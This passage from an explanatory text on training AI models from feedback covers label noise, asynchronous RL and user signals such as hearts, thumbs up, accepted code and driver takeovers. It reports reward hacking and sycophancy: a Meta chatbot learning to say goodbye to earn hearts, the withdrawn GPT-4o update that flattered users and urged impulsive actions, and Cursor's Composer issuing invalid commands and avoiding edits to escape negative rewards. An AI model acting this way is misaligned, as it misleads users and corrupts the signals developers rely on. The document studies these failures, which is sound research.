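Real labeling errors are unlikely to be so easy to undo. The simulated flips followed a formula of the same form as the one the second model fits, although Xu and colleagues gave that model only the answers' lengths as input. The result also depends on a warm-up period, in which the second model trains before the two models start taking turns. In one setting with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate was 82.9% with the warm-up and 53.2% without it.

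On UltraFeedback, a dataset with smaller differences between answers, the damage was less regular. The accuracy of standard DPO fell from 68.2% with no added flips to 51.9% with 40% of labels flipped, which is close to chance. Its win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.4% with 20% flipped, but rose to 64.4% with 40%. Training on the flipped labels may have happened to produce a trait that the judge scored highly, such as a particular length. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 40% of labels flipped, modeling the flips raised accuracy from 65.0% to 78.9% and the win rate from 56.1% to 68.5%.

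### Training on older answers

After the reward model has learned from the labels, the policy still has to generate millions of tokens and learn from their scores. Answers differ greatly in length, so a system that waits for the longest one in every batch leaves many processors idle. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating answers while others update the policy. This saves time, but the policy learns partly from answers that older versions generated.

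In 2026, controlled studies of this staleness used math problems with automatically checked answers, so the rewards were immediate and almost free of errors. With preference labels, a reward model would supply the scores, and it could also be out of date. None of these studies tested how the two kinds of staleness combine.

Li and colleagues found that older answers slow early learning, and they traced much of the staleness to a backlog. When the system generates answers faster than it trains on them, finished answers pile up, and each policy update makes them one version older. The backlog doesn't speed up training, because the training machines are already busy, so Li and colleagues discard the surplus. If 1,500 answers are ready and the target is 1,000, the system aims to reject a third of them.

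Rejecting the oldest answers would remove too many solutions to hard problems, because these take the longest to write. The system therefore checks how much the probabilities of an answer's earlier tokens have changed under the newer policy before discarding it. If they have hardly changed, the system counts little of the writing time toward the answer's age, though it always counts all the time the answer spent waiting in the pile.

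### Lag and learning rate

The difference between the policy that generated an answer and the current policy depends on both how many versions out of date the answer is and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Sixteen updates at one learning rate can move the policy about as far as eight updates at twice that rate.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the combined effect in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. GRPO is a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem. The researchers trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters. After every 8, 16 or 32 updates, they copied the latest policy to the machines writing the answers. The table shows the update at which training collapsed, meaning the reward dropped suddenly and severely. The results were the same for both models.

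| Updates between copies | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run stayed stable depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate. All runs with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less were stable, and all runs with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Further runs with an interval of 32 remained stable at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, which places the boundary between that value and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. A developer who doubles the interval therefore has to halve the learning rate to keep training equally stable. That usually slows learning per update, which offsets some of the time that asynchronous training saves.

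Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. With an interval of 32, reducing the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, training was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Some unstable runs improved well at first, so early progress is poor evidence that a setting is stable.

The agreement in the table is exact partly because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when a new copy of the policy began to write answers. With an interval of 32, the recorded times are therefore multiples of 32. Most settings had only one run, although three runs with the larger Llama model at that interval gave identical times. The thresholds also vary between models. Qwen3-8B, which they tested only with an interval of 16, lasted twice as long as the Llama models at each learning rate that made it collapse.

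The additive delay bounds don't predict such a collapse because they apply to algorithms built to handle late feedback. Standard GRPO has only limited protection against differences between the old and new policies.

### A method that tolerates long lags

The standard correction for stale answers is an importance weight, the probability of the answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Answers that are more likely under the current policy count for more. The weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token, so small differences compound. If each token of a 500-token answer is 1% more likely under the current policy, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and the answer can dominate the update. Developers usually cap the weights, which makes the correction inexact.

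Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid these weights. For each answer yᵢ to a prompt x, their method calculates the reward minus the usual KL penalty:

$$R_i = r_i - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}$$

Under the policy that maximizes the average of R, every possible answer has the same R. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.5, the two values are equal once training has made the correct answer 7.4 times as likely relative to the wrong one as it was under π₀. Training on a group of m answers therefore reduces

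$$\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{R_i/\beta}\Big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i$$

which is zero only when all the values of R in the group are equal. This condition applies to any answer, no matter which version of the policy wrote it, so a stale answer can still show where the current policy falls short. The stale answers do need to include the kinds of answer that the current policy might write.

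In the experiments, the current policy generated a large set of answers and was then updated between 8 and 128 times on successive parts of that set before generating more. At the longest delay, 128 updates, the last answers were 127 updates old when they were used. The new method kept its accuracy over the whole range, while GRPO and AGRO, a closely related method, got worse. Capped importance weights helped GRPO at a delay of 128, but it still scored lower than the new method.

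Even at a delay of eight updates, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6% on five math tests with the new method, compared with 45.1% for AGRO and 42.6% for GRPO. The result depends on replacing π₀ with the current policy every 160 updates; when Zhang and Zhang kept π₀ fixed, the average fell to 33.0%.

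## Feedback from products in use

People using a product give feedback while trying to get something done, whereas paid raters judge answers as their job. Users might give a thumbs up, complain, accept a suggestion, or take over the steering wheel. Companies can collect millions of these signals at almost no cost, and the signals usually concern the current version of the model. But most carry little information, and users give them in circumstances that favor some kinds of behavior over others.

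### Rare hearts and frequent complaints

Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a message, which the company calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about one message in 1,000 gets one. At that rate, learning whether a message got a heart provides 0.011 bits on average, so one bit takes about 90 messages. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts. It would take roughly 100 million messages to collect that many hearts.

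Follow-up messages are a richer source. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 of them from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% contained no explicit feedback on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. At these frequencies, a three-value label carries at most 0.74 bits on average. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in more than half of the later messages in 109 conversations read by hand. It also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing detail as feedback, which may explain the higher share.

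A complaint can also explain what was wrong. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model use the complaints to rewrite poorly received answers, then trained on the rewritten versions. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead uses a single user reply to score every token in the original answer, by comparing the token's probability with and without the reply in the model's context. The method resembles on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model after it has seen the reply. It improved results on standard tests of instruction following.

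Some of this feedback is wrong in a consistent direction. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of 186,000. Without the correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing was right and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests that deserved an answer, so it favored answering almost anything. These labels had this effect despite being 0.3% of the dataset because they were all wrong in the same direction, like the content-dependent flips in the experiments on preference labels.

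### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues measured the effect of training on such a signal. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to the predicted heart rate, with the weights for helpfulness and safety held fixed. They then compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
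|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed something unclear.

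The versions differed only in that weight, so the reward caused these changes. The test also shows that a rare signal requires a lot of data. Each version answered at least a million prompts, which at the normal rate means about 1,000 hearts, but the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from 0.7% to 19%.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept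 flattery in check.

OpenAI's review before launch didn't stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and sided with the users. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs up and down, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model that won approval by flattery would do well on both.

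The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its process so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can block a launch even when A/B results are good. The company added tests for flattery, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some users. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

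This record shows that an update can be popular and still be bad, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to compare versions that differed only in that reward, as Meta did with hearts.

Another Meta team used such signals more cautiously. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict five user signals, including hearts, but the data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, so they kept paid annotators' preferences as the main reward. They used only two of the signals, a thumbs up and whether the user replied within ten minutes, to help select training examples.

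In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public achieved the company's aim of increasing engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Each release combined new data, new reward models and further training, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the user signals. The choice of signal also affects what the model learns. Rewarding hearts favors ending a conversation, whereas quick replies favor prolonging it, and neither signal directly measures whether users got what they wanted.

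### Accepted code suggestions

Programming tools get feedback as programmers work. The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. The model behind this feature handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

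$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which works best on data from the current policy, so it releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas Lambert describes weekly batches for paid labels. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mainly learned to leave out suggestions that people would have rejected.

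That is useful, since unwanted suggestions are distracting, but when the model shows nothing, there is no feedback on whether a suggestion would have helped. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that offer help unasked, calls this selective feedback and warns that rewarding visible acceptance favors moments when a suggestion is easy to accept. For example, a closing bracket is easier to accept than ten lines of new code, even if the ten lines would save more time.

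In 2026 Cursor applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates, tests and releases the model. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy enough to require large batches. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

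Composer learned to exploit missing feedback in two ways. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those examples as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

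The delay depends on the task. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result.

### The code that users keep

A model's developer learns little about what the user wanted from an accepted suggestion, and even less from a rejected one. The code the user finally writes is a full example of what they wanted. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained on that code at the Chinese company Tencent.

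Their software records the text before and after the cursor whenever the editor requests a suggestion. As long as both remain in place and the cursor stays between them, the software treats the gap as unfinished. When the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, it takes the code in the gap as the right answer. A language model then cuts this code to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe code. The method also covers cases where the user ignored the suggestion and typed something else, so it avoids part of the selective feedback problem.

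The tool had more than 10,000 daily users, who averaged 273 requests each, or at least 2.7 million requests a day in total. The main training set contained only 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's traffic. Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the improvement was not limited to Tencent's own programmers.

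The share of all code that came from the model grew much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company. Acceptance can rise without a matching increase in useful code if a model makes fewer or shorter suggestions. Dong and colleagues also changed how they extracted, trimmed, checked and mixed examples during the five months, so the overall gain doesn't show how much each step contributed. They didn't compare their method with training on acceptances alone, so the value of the richer signal is untested. The code a user keeps may also be a quick workaround, which is a poor example for a model to learn from.

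### Why a driver took over

A driver who takes the wheel replaces the system's choice with their own, as a programmer does when overwriting a suggestion. The takeover shows that the driver preferred to steer at that moment, but not why. The car may have been about to hit someone, or the driver may have been nervous or wanted a different route. A drive without takeovers doesn't prove that the car drove well either, since people tolerate some poor driving, as the training experiments showed.

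Takeovers can also be very rare. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 kilometers per takeover for automated vehicles in the United States, which is 940 hours at 50 kilometers an hour. The car therefore has to learn a lot from each takeover, and learning from a meaningless one is harmful.

Zhou and colleagues analyzed 2,843 takeovers from automated cars being tested in Chinese cities. Their method looks for a reason for each takeover in the behavior of other road users. A network trained on the driving system's past experience predicts 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under these predictions, the situation is probably new to the driving system. The method searches backward from the takeover for the first such event and, if it finds none, discards the takeover as casual.

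To test this, the researchers took 2,400 moments of normal driving and treated each as a casual takeover. The method correctly found no reason for 92.5% of them. But a method that labeled every takeover casual would have scored 100%, so the figure doesn't measure how many real failures the method misses.

The training results are better evidence. The researchers rebuilt 200 cases in the CARLA simulator, 100 of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a car cutting in after overtaking, and trained on fewer than 5% of each type. The simulation replays the surprising behavior or lets the road users involved react to the car from that point on, so the car practices more than one version of the event. The table compares this method with replaying the recording unchanged and with choosing the starting moment at random.

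| Training method | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cutting in: passed | Cutting in: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged recording | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Random starting moment | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| Inferred reason | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

In the remaining cases the car got stuck, which happened in 39% of crossings after training from random moments. Attributing the mistake to the wrong moment therefore made the car too cautious. Training from the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement, because the mistake had usually happened earlier.

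### Drivers who react late

A driver's correction is also a demonstration, but often a late one. Suppose a car should slow down for a pedestrian but doesn't, and the driver brakes three seconds later. A model that imitates the whole recording learns to drive on for three seconds and then brake hard.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or professional testers supervised the system. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. Navigation problems account for 35.8% of the original logs and lane changes for 33.5%. A vehicle can miss a turn without other road users behaving strangely, so the method of Zhou and colleagues could wrongly discard many of these takeovers as casual.

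The researchers move the driver's correction to an earlier time. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the shifted path is

$$p(s + \Delta) - p(\Delta)$$

where Δ runs from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. With a shift of two seconds, the driver who braked at second 3 now brakes at second 1. At 50 kilometers an hour, that is 28 meters sooner.

Some shifted paths run off the road, and some takeovers were unnecessary. The method therefore adds the driving model's own planned paths, with random variations, and trains a second network to score all the candidates. This network learns to favor paths close to those in normal driving and in human driving after a takeover, and to give a lower score to what the car actually did in the six seconds before a takeover. A candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only if its score is clearly higher, which happened for about a third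 of the targets in that six-second window.

The researchers tested the updated models in 587 difficult scenes rebuilt from other takeover recordings. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, direct imitation of the recordings raised this to 75.3%, and the new method reached 81.6%. In scenes where another car cut in, direct imitation did slightly worse than the original model (84.9% against 86.9%), while the new method reached 92.7%.

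The longest shifts seem to have helped most. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 75.3% with only the half-second shift, 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. This suggests that many corrections came about two seconds too late, although the longer range also gave the scoring network more candidates to choose from.

The other vehicles in these scenes repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, and Ren and colleagues report no results from real roads. Every scene also came from a drive that someone had interrupted, so the success rates don't show whether the update made the car better or worse in the far more common situations where nobody takes over.
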